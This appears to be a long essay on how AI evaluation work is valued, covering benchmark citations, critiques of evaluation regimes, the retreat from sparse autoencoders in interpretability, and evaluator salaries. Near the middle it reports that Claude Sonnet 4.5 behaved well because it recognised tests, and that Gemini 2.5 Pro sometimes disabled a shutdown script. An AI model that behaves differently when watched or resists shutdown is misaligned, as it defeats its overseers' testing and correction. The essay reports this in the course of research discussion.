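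Other mistakes on his list make an evaluation inconvenient to use. He can't think of a great evaluation without a single-number score, and he thinks the first version of HELM, a Stanford project that measured many qualities at once, had far too many metrics. BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, was one of his favourites and gave a lot of useful information, but it was painful to run and never caught on, so it failed by his definition.

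An ambitious evaluator who read this advice would put a lot of effort into promotion. Wei usually offers to run his evaluations on other people's models, because people whose models do well will spread the word. He also recommends winning over managers, who can get their staff to use a test. Promotion is sensible, because an unused test helps nobody, but it takes time from the kind of checking that made the careful team's result look less precise. Freiesleben and Zezulka want benchmark makers to stay in close contact with users for a different reason, so that users understand which conclusions a benchmark's design supports.

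Near the end of his post, Wei says that work on evaluations can be painful and is "usually not rewarded as much as modeling work". He has experience of both, which gives the remark some weight, but he makes it in passing and doesn't say whether he means esteem, promotion or pay. He also says that a key job of a team leader is to decide which evaluation the team should try to improve on, so choosing a test may carry a lot of authority in a laboratory even if building one brings little reward.

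*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's argument that if researchers can only get high-status publications by reporting the best accuracy, their safest choice is to make small improvements to methods that already work. Benchmarks then strongly influence who gains status, but most of the status goes to the people with the high scores.

Wei's least successful benchmark, on images of diseased tissue, received 40 citations, which he attributes to its specialised subject. It would rank far below his popular benchmarks by citation count, no matter how well it measured what doctors need.

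### Is the low esteem deserved?

Some critics think that much evaluation work does not deserve more credit than it gets. One researcher, who generally supports the field, judges proposals by four criteria and reports often seeing proposals that fail all four. First, the property being tested should be rigorously measurable, which rules out predicting an AI system's economic impact from tests of the model alone. Second, the test should be informative over a wide range of ability, because a pass-or-fail test is useful only around the time that models begin to pass. Third, it should examine something, such as hacking, that clearly worries more people than those already convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. Fourth, it should lead to a useful response. A team could get every detail of the 200-task example right and still not know what anyone should do if the model scored 90%.

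This researcher believes that evaluations are unusually easy to start and hard to do well. On this view, building them is scientific research, so a few will be extremely good and many will be worth little, but the ease of starting hides this. The position is almost the opposite of the "mere engineering" view, which assumes that any competent person could do the job. The researcher listed worries but did not count bad evaluations, and also wanted funders to keep supporting talented people in the field.

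If the criticism is right, the average evaluation deserves little esteem. Most people don't have time to inspect a test closely, so they may judge a researcher by the reputation of the field. A careful evaluator would then get less credit than someone who did equally good and useful work in interpretability. That is a prestige discount, even if people are right about the average evaluation. Better checks on quality would help careful evaluators more than general praise for evaluation would.

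Weak tests also cause problems for everyone else. Mayne points out that they make it harder to tell whether attempts to reduce a risk are working, and that alarming demonstrations can keep money committed to one kind of threat long after the evidence has changed. Evaluators do criticise each other on these grounds. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a paper from the UK AI Security Institute about flawed methods in studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Sören Mindermann, who has worked on such studies, replied that the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests, and the institute's paper praised one study's control condition. The dispute was more about models' tendencies than their capabilities, but one would expect a science to include arguments over control conditions.

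Others doubt that better methods can solve the problem. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI systems can adapt to a test more thoroughly than people do, without anyone needing to understand the test or plan the adaptation. Stricter protocols would help, but measurement would remain "inherently unstable", so institutions need ways to notice when their tests have stopped working. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim responds to such doubts by arguing that people who don't evaluate AI usually rely on impressions instead. He thinks that even bad evaluations provide some information if people understand what the evaluators tested. That condition is hard to meet, since changing a prompt's formatting can change a score substantially, but evaluators can explain what a score means.

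*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a 2026 critique by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, objects to how evaluation is organised and hardly discusses test quality. It argues that outside evaluations only help if the law requires them and forces companies to act on the results. Its author knew of no model that an external evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. It also argues that companies should have to prove their research safe, whereas evaluators accept the burden of proving a model dangerous. It disputes the evaluators' independence because they need the companies' permission to test models and many of their senior staff used to work at those companies. It quotes METR's head telling 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't describe METR's work up to then as "meaningful oversight", since confidentiality agreements had left staff without formal permission to raise an alarm.

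People who replied to the critique pointed out that the European Union, South Korea and several American states already have AI laws. One said that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires external evaluation of the most serious risks. This addresses the claim that no rules call for outside tests more than the demand that companies must act on bad results. Several argued that lawmakers find it easier to require tests that evaluators already know how to run, so the evaluation work has to come first. On independence, one compared AI with finance, where regulators also hire people from the industry because few others understand it. Another agreed with the critique on this point and wanted some evaluators to come from entirely outside the AI companies' social circle.

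Someone who accepts the critique has good reason to avoid evaluation organisations because of doubts about their usefulness and independence, but no reason to think the work is easy or unscientific. The critique also remarks on how popular evaluations are in AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with a general lack of esteem for them there. *What’s the deal with evals*, which is also sceptical, describes funders as "particularly enchanted" with evaluations and raises the concern that each new test gives companies another score to compete over. One guess in the discussion of that post is that funders like having a finished test to show, whereas money spent on theory may produce nothing tangible. If so, the visible products that make evaluation look like engineering also help it attract money.

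## 2025: the claim that evaluation is now the harder problem

Wei had remarked that evaluation is usually rewarded less than modelling. In April 2025 Shunyu Yao, then his colleague at OpenAI, argued in *The Second Half* that the field was about to change. Yao had helped to develop both ReAct, a method for getting language models to alternate between reasoning and acting, and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. In his view, researchers had spent the first half of AI's development solving problems, and would spend the second deciding which problems to solve and how to measure progress on them.

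### Yao's argument

Yao once asked a Stanford class to name the most influential AI papers. Their answers included the Transformer, GPT-3 and AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which are all methods or models rather than tests. Yao thinks methods got more credit partly because they were harder to create. Inventing the Transformer took a lot of insight and engineering, while making a benchmark often meant scoring something people already do, such as translation or chess. Methods were also more general. The Transformer first succeeded at translation, then led to progress in vision, language and many other areas.

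If methods really were more widely useful, some of their extra credit reflects that usefulness rather than the lower prestige of evaluation work. The claim that methods were harder is less convincing, because Rendle and colleagues re-ran comparisons of film-rating methods, and their results suggest that good testing was hard too.

Yao next argues that a general recipe now solves most tasks researchers give it. Yao explains this through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a system needs a learning algorithm, an environment to act in, and priors, meaning what it already knows. For decades researchers worked mostly on algorithms. OpenAI then turned games, websites and computer programs into training environments. Its systems learned to play the video game Dota, but what they learned in one environment didn't carry over to another.

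They lacked the priors that training on huge amounts of text later supplied. Even those weren't enough at first. A language model that Yao trained in 2019 to play text adventures needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and still couldn't play a new one. A person does better because they can stop and think that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that a locked chest might contain one. Once researchers let models reason in words before acting, the models could apply what they had learned from text to unfamiliar tasks.

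This recipe makes it less rewarding to invent a method for one task. In Yao's example, a specialised method improves performance by 5%, and the next general model improves it by 30% without being designed for that task. Harder benchmarks don't help for long, because the recipe solves them sooner and sooner. Wei gives a reason to expect this in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. His "verifier's rule" is that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

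Yao concluded in 2025 that researchers should question how they evaluate AI, not just write harder tests. He pointed out that AI had won medals in mathematics and programming contests while the economy had hardly changed, and he blamed tests that differ from real work. For instance, most tests give a model its instructions and leave it alone until it finishes, whereas a customer service agent has to keep talking to the customer.

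Most tests also treat tasks as independent, but a software engineer gets better at fixing a codebase as she gets to know it. Suppose system A fixes 60% of the bugs in a codebase no matter how many it has seen, while system B starts at 40% and gains one percentage point with each bug it tries, up to 80%. A standard benchmark, which wipes the systems' memory between tasks, would score A at 60% and B at 40%. Over 100 bugs in a row, A would fix about 60 and B about 72. Yao says that academia lacks the benchmarks to show why memory matters, and perhaps the courage to question the assumption of independence.

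These are good criticisms of existing tests, and they make a reasonable case that deciding what to measure has become a scarcer skill, but scarce skills don't always bring esteem. Yao compares the new mindset to a product manager's, and the rewards he describes are companies worth billions or trillions of dollars and new methods that go beyond the recipe. In his account, good evaluations matter mainly because they lead to products and methods, which could keep getting most of the credit. He also says little about validating the benchmarks already in use.

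### Famous methods and ordinary tests

Yao supports his account of the first half with citation counts. ImageNet had less than a third as many citations as AlexNet. The Transformer paper had over 160,000, while the report on its main benchmark, the WMT'14 translation contest, had about 1,300.

He started with some of the most famous methods in the field's history and looked up the benchmarks used to test them. This selection would favour methods even if papers about methods and benchmarks were equally well cited overall.

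Suppose 1,000 methods and 1,000 benchmarks get their citations from the same very uneven distribution, in which the top 10% of papers receive half of all citations. Researchers use language datasets about this unevenly, according to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). A simple formula for such distributions is

P(X > x) = (x₀ / x)^α,

where X is a paper's citation count, x₀ is the lowest possible count, and a smaller α means more inequality. The top 10% receive half of the citations when α is about 1.43. The median paper then has 2^(1/α) × x₀, or about 1.6x₀, citations. The most-cited of 1,000 papers typically has about (1,000 / ln 2)^(1/α) × x₀, or 160x₀. So the leading method would have around 100 times as many citations as the median benchmark, even though the two groups are identical.

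WMT'14 was better known than the median benchmark, so selection may explain less of the real gap than it does in this example. But the Transformer beat far more than 1,000 other methods. ImageNet and AlexNet are a better comparison because each is an extreme success of its kind, and their ratio is only a little over 3 to 1. Even this ratio may overstate the gap, since researchers who use ImageNet can cite either the 2009 paper on the dataset or a 2015 paper on the contest.

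Starting with famous benchmarks would produce the opposite bias. Nearly all papers that mention CIFAR-10, for instance, must have fewer citations than CIFAR-10.

### A fairer comparison

One could avoid both biases by sorting every paper from one conference in one year into benchmarks and methods, then comparing their median citation counts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a large machine learning conference, though much of the data exists. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) collected citation counts for 60,406 main-track papers from seven AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR, between 2014 and 2024. The papers had over 6 million citations, an average of about 100 each. Someone would still have to label them by type and add those from the NeurIPS benchmark track.

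The closest published comparison supports Yao, but it comes from software engineering. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* found that data papers at the MSR conference typically had fewer citations than other MSR papers, both overall and when it weighted the samples by year. Yet more than a third of the research that built on these datasets appeared in top-tier conferences and journals. A dataset of software projects isn't quite a benchmark, though, and citation habits may differ between the fields.

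Language research gives a different impression. *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (2020) looked at about 27,000 papers, including some from shared tasks, which are contests like DARPA's where many groups work on the same test. The shared-task papers had higher mean and median citations than papers from conferences below the top tier. They include papers by the winning contestants as well as by the organisers, so the figures don't isolate the credit for making tests. Only about 56% of all the papers studied had at least ten citations, so the report on WMT'14, a shared task, was very highly cited for its field with 1,300.

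Successful benchmarks gain citations at different speeds. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) ranked datasets by citations per month up to December 2019, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, came first. ARC, a set of school science questions, had only 58 citations after 20 months but later became a standard test for large language models, including GPT-3. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Google and OpenAI competed over, appeared at ICLR in 2021 and has thousands of citations, compared with an average of about 100 for papers at the leading conferences.

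A researcher who builds a benchmark is unlikely to produce the next MMLU. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* found that, among language datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% were used in as many papers as all the rest combined. This doesn't show that benchmarks are a worse bet than methods, since many methods papers are also rarely cited. But it does mean that a list of famous benchmarks, like Yao's list of famous methods, is a poor guide to the usual reward.

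A proper comparison of medians would still measure use more than esteem, and Schlenker's study of mathematics showed how far the two can diverge. Yao's question to the Stanford class may be better evidence of esteem than his citation counts, because he was asking people what they thought. But the question was informal, and an influential paper isn't always an admired one.

### Borrowing from older sciences

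A month before Yao's essay, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, had also complained that common benchmarks often lack validity. They came from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. They added that improvised testing of each system rarely scales, and drew three lessons from fields where mistakes can kill people, such as transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals: measures have to apply to real-world performance, people have to keep refining them, and AI evaluation needs its own institutions and norms.

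Refining existing measures would require a different kind of credit from the kind Yao describes. He wants researchers to invent new ways of testing, but someone who spends five years improving the same test has no new benchmark to show a hiring committee. Drug companies employ statisticians who specialise in designing trials, and regulators employ others who can tell whether a trial is any good. If AI had similar institutions, careful evaluators would have more employers who could recognise their work, even if the rest of the field still preferred new methods.

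Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, look to the social sciences instead. Social scientists often have to measure things that people define differently, such as democracy or intelligence, so they have to argue about the definition before they can write good questions. They propose bringing more kinds of expertise into those arguments, which could also bring in people whose careers depend less on what machine learning conferences reward. Wallach and Angelina Wang contributed to both papers, so the two proposals aren't independent support for the same idea.

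### Interpretability fails some of its tests

Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was testing its favourite technique, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to describe the activity inside a language model as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. They had high hopes that each feature would match a concept people could recognise. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes tens of millions of dollars going into interpretability, followed by confusion and misery in 2024 and 2025.

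One source of doubt was an experiment that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published in spring 2025. They wanted to detect requests for harmful help with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They expected a probe restricted to a few features to pick up the concept of harm and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. To check, they trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, which included tricks for getting around the model's safeguards that the probes had never seen.

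Ordinary probes, which could use all the activity, were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe with only one feature couldn't even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of examples but clearly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice accidental differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

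Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found that simple alternatives could match several of the technique's apparent successes (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). Two members of the DeepMind team worked on that paper, so it isn't fully independent. The comparisons resemble those that Rendle and colleagues ran on recommender systems, except that some of the people running these had put their own work into the new method.

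One interpretability researcher objected to the test, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, so the failure was weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right concepts. This was a fair objection about validation, but Smith and colleagues had said they wouldn't have changed course because of the probing result alone. Other projects had also had poor results using autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. Later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders more directly, on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. In agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher who hadn't benefited from the technique still called it the best attempt so far at finding a model's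 concepts.

### Google DeepMind's partial retreat

By September 2025 the team's leader, Neel Nanda, had become more pessimistic about the field's larger goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead, although the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Around the start of December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more immediate safety problems.

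The team gave two main reasons. Models had started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as apparent scheming, and ambitious interpretability had made disappointing progress. Autoencoders' descriptions of a model's activity, for example, left out a good deal, and the omissions showed no sign of going away. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and had judged them partly by how accurately they reproduced that activity, but in retrospect it didn't know what a better score had meant. It now recommends choosing a task with a clear result that should improve only if the research is getting closer to its real goal.

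Its main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving on existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing just one pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Interpretability repaired an evaluation here, although the evaluation tested the model's tendencies and not its capabilities.

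In another case, DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They found from its written reasoning, without needing to look inside the model, that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its mathematics problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutting down came first, it always complied.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also admits that interpretability researchers, including its own team, have a strong bias towards "fancy" techniques that satisfy them intellectually. The team expects curiosity-driven basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing. This supports the idea that interpretability attracted people partly because it is interesting. The team also assures readers that its recommended tasks don't mean "boring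 benchmarks". It was trying to persuade people to measure their progress, and evidently expected the comparison with benchmarks to put some of them off.

### Those who disagreed

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, replied that the field shouldn't give up on fully understanding networks. An engineer who understands why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working, which matters if future AI is very different from today's. He also thought progress had been faster than the pessimists claimed. In 2022, researchers needed over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's group could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it had specially trained to be easier to interpret.

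Gao also noticed that few researchers wanted to write papers using stricter measures, because their results would be less impressive. The strictest measures he knew of gave every existing interpretability technique a score of zero. He asked the field to value rigour more. Careful capability evaluators have the same incentive problem, which suggests that the low reward for checking isn't limited to evaluation research.

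One person replied to Gao that no human could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail. On that view, ambitious researchers would have to settle for partial understanding, much as the pragmatists do. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, which appeared the same month, argued that both approaches had something important to offer, including the pragmatists' insistence on actual behaviour and data, but that each had missed something.

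Another critic worried that DeepMind's approach would discourage curiosity, since nobody could have predicted the practical effects of Newton's or Darwin's work. The same critic considered mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations almost the only reliably good parts of AI safety, and was unsure whether evaluations helped, did harm or made no difference. The critic complained that much of the field, including METR's kind of evaluation, aimed to persuade politicians and had stopped trying to make models safe. A researcher who disagreed replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The critic's low opinion of evaluation rests on doubt about its usefulness, so it isn't clear evidence of a prestige discount.

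### Did evaluation gain the esteem that interpretability lost?

Interpretability had enjoyed esteem in AI safety. One long-standing sceptic responded to DeepMind's announcement by blaming a "genius worship culture" for the approach's years of dominance. Outside that community, interpretability was less esteemed. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability researchers were used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal", even as their successes were multiplying. Benchmark developers make much the same complaint, so feeling undervalued doesn't distinguish the two groups.

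Some people moved towards evaluation, including one researcher involved in the autoencoder experiments who said they had since worked mostly on model internals and evaluations. But the team as a whole planned to study how training changes models, examine models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length. Its work became closer to evaluation because it wanted to explain worrying behaviour and check its own methods against simple alternatives, but it didn't become a capability evaluation team.

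Not everyone gave up on the ambitious version. In *on optimism for interpretability*, the company Goodfire still thought interpretability could help build advanced AI that people understand, though it had a commercial reason to say so. Interpretability also still attracted more applicants per stream than evaluation did in the summer 2026 applications to MATS. Some of those interpretability streams may have offered pragmatic work, in which case newcomers could have followed DeepMind's team without leaving the field.

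## 2025 and 2026: demand, pay and funding for evaluators

If researchers think less of evaluation than of other work, employers may have to pay evaluators more to attract equally good people, a premium economists call a compensating differential. By 2026 evaluators near San Francisco could earn over $300,000 a year, but so could interpretability and alignment researchers, and Anthropic advertised much higher top salaries for interpretability. Evaluation therefore wasn't clearly better paid than competing fields.

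Most of the evidence comes from job advertisements, which show what employers say they will pay. This may differ from what people accept. The figures also leave out the value of shares, which can be a large part of pay at an AI company.

### What employers ask for

In January 2026, Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* described a technical leadership role. The new hire would design the platform that tests models during training, invent ways to measure their abilities and contribute to publications. Anthropic welcomed applicants with a background in psychometrics.

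Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, from the same month, sounds more like an invitation to join a new science. It lists the team's best-known papers and tells applicants that "the first textbook is years away". Applicants needed a strong research record in some field and some experience of interpretability. The contrast in job titles is less sharp than these two advertisements suggest, because everyone on the team writes code, and Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* mentions that the team was hiring research engineers as well as research scientists.

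By June Anthropic had rewritten the evaluation advertisement, and the job sounded more like operations. The evaluator would be on call during training runs. If a score suddenly looked wrong, they would have only hours to find out whether the cause was the model, the data or the software running the test. One sample project was to take an unreliable testing system and "make it boring". Anthropic no longer mentioned publications, only communicating results within the company and, where appropriate, outside it. The job still included building tests from scratch and validating them, so the evaluator would do research that outsiders might never see.

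OpenAI mixes the two kinds of work more. In its June 2026 job advert for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, OpenAI called the hire an engineer in the title and a researcher in the text. The hire would build tasks for both training and testing models, and study how reliable the company's measurements are. The advert said people in this role had built several public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and PaperBench, so the job could bring public credit. OpenAI also wanted people who would build necessary systems even when the work was "not glamorous", a phrase that describes the infrastructure work more than evaluation itself.

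Much of OpenAI's evaluation work is in jobs with other names. The *Researcher, Alignment Science* job includes developing tests for scheming and other failures, training models and producing publishable research. *Researcher, Alignment* also includes designing evaluations, and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* has both training and evaluation in its title. Someone in these jobs can build a test one month and a training method the next, and can get credit for the method even if colleagues aren't very impressed by the test.

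Other employers have stopped separating scientists from engineers, at least in their advertisements. METR uses one advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, to recruit research engineers, research scientists and leaders of research streams, as it did with the slightly earlier *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The AI Security Institute advertises for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on a team working on model transparency, and uses the same joint title for its team that tests whether people could misuse models. A later employer couldn't tell from such a title whether someone had mostly written software or designed studies.

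Google DeepMind's job titles don't divide neatly by field either. It advertised for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* and a *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) within the same broad area. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* includes interpretability among an engineer's duties. In another version of that advertisement, Google DeepMind listed five priorities, including interpretability and "alignment stress testing". The list didn't name capability evaluation, though the team also used evaluations to advise executives on risk.

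These advertisements are too few to show how often evaluators are called engineers across the field. They suggest, though, that Anthropic's contrast between an evaluation engineer and an interpretability scientist doesn't reliably hold at other employers.

### Pay near San Francisco

The table compares annual ranges from 2026, all for jobs in the United States and most of them in or near San Francisco.

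| Employer | Job | Month | Advertised range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model evaluations, research engineer | January | $300,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability, research scientist | January | $315,000–560,000 |
| Anthropic | Model evaluations, research engineer | June | $320,000–485,000 |
| METR | Research staff | March | $250,000–450,000 |
| METR | Research staff | June | $286,000–503,000 |
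| OpenAI | Evaluations and environments, research engineer | June | $205,000–380,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment science, researcher | June | $250,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety, training and evaluations, researcher | September | $380,000–500,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Loss of control, research scientist | June | $174,000–253,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment, research engineer | July | $174,000–253,000 |

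METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries compete with those of top AI laboratories, and the claim looks accurate. In June its salary range was higher at both ends than the ranges for OpenAI's evaluation and alignment science jobs. Its lowest salary was also above Google DeepMind's highest, $253,000, though Google's target bonus of 15% would bring that to about $291,000, just above METR's minimum.

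The claim is only about base salaries. METR is a non-profit, so it has no shares to offer. An evaluator offered a $400,000 base salary by both METR and an AI company might give up a lot of money by choosing METR, depending on how many shares the company offered and what they turned out to be worth.

Anthropic's salary ranges are the best evidence that evaluators earn less than interpretability researchers. In January the ranges for the two jobs started only $15,000 apart, but the maximum was $405,000 for evaluation and $560,000 for interpretability. In June, according to a jobs site, Anthropic advertised the interpretability job at $350,000 to $850,000. The maximum for evaluation was then $485,000, so the gap at the top had grown from $155,000 to $365,000.

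A prestige discount could produce this gap, but so could a difference in seniority. The interpretability job may have been open to everyone from beginners to famous scientists, while the evaluation job covered fewer levels. Anthropic clearly wanted room for exceptional interpretability researchers, because their January salary range went $135,000 above the range for the team's managers. Anthropic also describes interpretability as one of its "core research bets" on safety, and a company may pay more for people it considers central to its plans. The salary for an interpretability research engineer in the same month would be a better comparison, since the evaluator has the same title.

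The entry requirements differed too. In 2025 Anthropic advertised a job testing models for dangerous capabilities at $315,000 to $425,000, and it was open to good engineers without previous AI research or expertise in the risks. Interpretability applicants in January 2026 needed research experience, but their salary range also started at $315,000.

Another advertisement casts more doubt on the pay gap. In April, an aggregator listed Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Post-Training Model Evaluations* at $500,000 to $850,000. If that is right, some evaluators had the same maximum pay as interpretability researchers and a much higher minimum. The aggregator's data need checking, because it lists Anthropic under aerospace engineering. This may also have been a different job from the one in the table, for people working more closely on the training of commercial models. In that case, being close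 to a company's main product affected pay more than the choice between evaluation and interpretability.

OpenAI's pay ranges follow the same pattern. Its June evaluation job paid less than its alignment science job, by $45,000 at the bottom of the range and $65,000 at the top. But by September its minimum for a researcher who both trained and tested safer agents was $380,000, the June maximum for the evaluation engineer. Jobs concerned with dangerous capabilities also paid well. OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) listed $310,000 to $460,000, and Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* reported that salary for the head of this work, excluding shares.

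At Google DeepMind, the mid-2026 ranges were the same for the scientist and the engineer. Older advertisements are slight evidence that pay differs between fields. In March 2025 the company offered an interpretability scientist $136,000 to $300,000, while the range for the 2026 job in risk assessment was $136,000 to $245,000. But it asked interpretability applicants for a PhD and a strong publication record, which would probably raise the top salary in any field.

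### Does it pay to be called a scientist?

The evaluation organisation METR once offered engineers more than scientists. In 2024 its pay range was $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers and $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists, so engineers could earn about 15% more at the top. This is hard to explain if people regard engineering as lesser work and pay follows esteem. METR probably had trouble finding engineers who could build its testing systems, since companies across the San Francisco area wanted similar people.

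In London, Apollo Research offered £100,000 to £200,000 plus shares for a *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)*, and the salary range was the same for its researchers studying scheming. The range is wide, so pay could still differ between individuals.

The British government pays less. The AI Security Institute says that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. In an advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher*, the package at Level 5, in the middle of the scale, was £105,000 to £115,000. Only £55,805 of that was base salary, and the rest was an allowance for technical talent. The institute's pension contribution, 28.97% of base salary, would add about £16,000 a year.

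A Level 5 evaluator at the institute would therefore earn slightly more than Apollo's minimum, while a Level 4 evaluator, on £85,000 to £95,000, would earn less. The Level 7 package was £145,000, which was £55,000 below Apollo's highest salary. The government had raised pay far above its normal scale, which it had to do to recruit people who could also work for AI companies. But pay depended on level, and an interpretability researcher hired at the same level would be on the same scale, so it didn't pay people extra for choosing evaluation.

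Job titles may affect authorship more than pay. Google DeepMind expected its interpretability scientist to publish and to influence the field, and OpenAI promised alignment scientists publishable work. Anthropic's June advertisement included no such promise to evaluators. The company might still let them publish, but a young researcher comparing the jobs would have reason to worry about having little to show the next employer.

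In *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, Apollo promised its evaluation engineers an intuition for how models behave "that almost no one else has". This intuition could make someone very good at the job, and colleagues would recognise it, but it would be harder to put on a CV than a paper.

### Are there more jobs?

A 2026 forum post claimed that vacancies in evaluation, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and preparedness were growing explosively. The claim is plausible, but the post gave no counts, and its author was promoting a website that tracks such jobs. The author also admitted having trouble deciding which jobs belonged in which category.

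Counting job advertisements would be misleading even if the jobs were well categorized. METR replaced several advertisements with one, so its vacancies could appear to fall while it was hiring more people. Anthropic's June listing for interpretability was a repost, so one continuing vacancy could be counted as two. A useful count would track the same employers over time and record how many people each wanted to hire, or how many started work.

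METR's own plans are better evidence of demand. In an advertisement for evaluation staff, METR said it wanted to run more evaluations, faster and more reliably. It had recently begun to measure models' tendencies and how easily people can monitor them. It was also building a successor to its best-known test, which estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Models had become nearly too capable for that test to measure. METR expected to run the successor over the following 6 to 18 months, so it needed people to build it while others kept testing new models.

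The salaries suggest that demand was rising too. Between March and June, METR raised the bottom of its salary range by 14% and the top by 12%. Anthropic raised the top salary for its model evaluation job by 20% between January and June, but if the jobs site is right, its top interpretability salary rose by 52% over the same months. Employers were competing for technical staff in general, so the increases don't show that evaluators had become especially scarce.

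Getting into the field can still be hard when there are more vacancies. In interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people on the hiring side, employers described receiving hundreds of applications for a single job. One job drew 670, though it was a special projects role and not a research one. Some positions still stayed empty for months, apparently because employers preferred leaving them unfilled to making a bad hire. One applicant went through eight hiring stages over eight months.

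METR's hiring process usually includes some combination of a coding test, take-home work, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR pays for the tests, travel and trial where visa and other rules allow. This process gives people without famous papers a chance to show what they can do, which may be a fairer way to judge evaluators than counting publications. But people who can't easily leave a job or enter the United States have less of a chance.

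### Who pays for all this?

The UK institute calls itself the "world's largest and best-funded team" dedicated to understanding the risks of advanced AI, and evaluation clearly had government support. If the institute had paid all 50 evaluators in its 2025 headcount the Level 5 minimum, their packages would have cost £5.25 million a year, excluding pensions and computing.

METR's payroll gives a sense of what evaluation cost outside government. If METR paid each of the 31 people in the same headcount the bottom of its June 2026 salary range, base salaries would total about $8.9 million a year. The true figure could be lower if METR pays its operations staff less, or much higher if it has grown. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to imagine spending $10 million on a research area over two years, and METR could be spending nearly that much on salaries in one year.

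Given these sums, it is hard to argue that funders looked down on evaluation. The sums are weaker evidence that funders would support a slow study of the validity of existing tests. A funder can point to METR's published results for each new model, while such a study may only reduce confidence in results the funder has already paid for. Funding for an organisation also pays for jobs with a set research programme, whereas a research grant can let its holder choose the question. Evaluation could therefore have plenty of organisational funding and still be a hard field in which to start an independent career.

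### Embedded evaluators and audits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This could create a new group of jobs at organisations that are not AI companies. It could also give outsiders more regular access to unreleased models, which they need to study how abilities change during training.

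Evaluators need more than access to build a research career. Two evaluators embedded in the same company could have very different jobs. One might run forty hacking exercises from an approved list, record the scores and sign a form. The other might be free to change the exercises, train the model on similar ones, and publish how much the score moved. Both help to oversee the company, but only the second can build a public reputation for finding better ways to test models. Which job an evaluator has may depend on the rules about confidentiality and who chooses the tests in the contract between the company and the evaluator's employer.

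State laws on audits could provide steadier demand for evaluators, because a company can withdraw a pledge more easily than it can ignore a law. These laws would probably favour jobs that follow fixed procedures over jobs with freedom to experiment, since auditors have to treat companies alike and defend their findings if a company challenges them. Many of these jobs would suit careful people who don't want to publish, and the field could use more such people.

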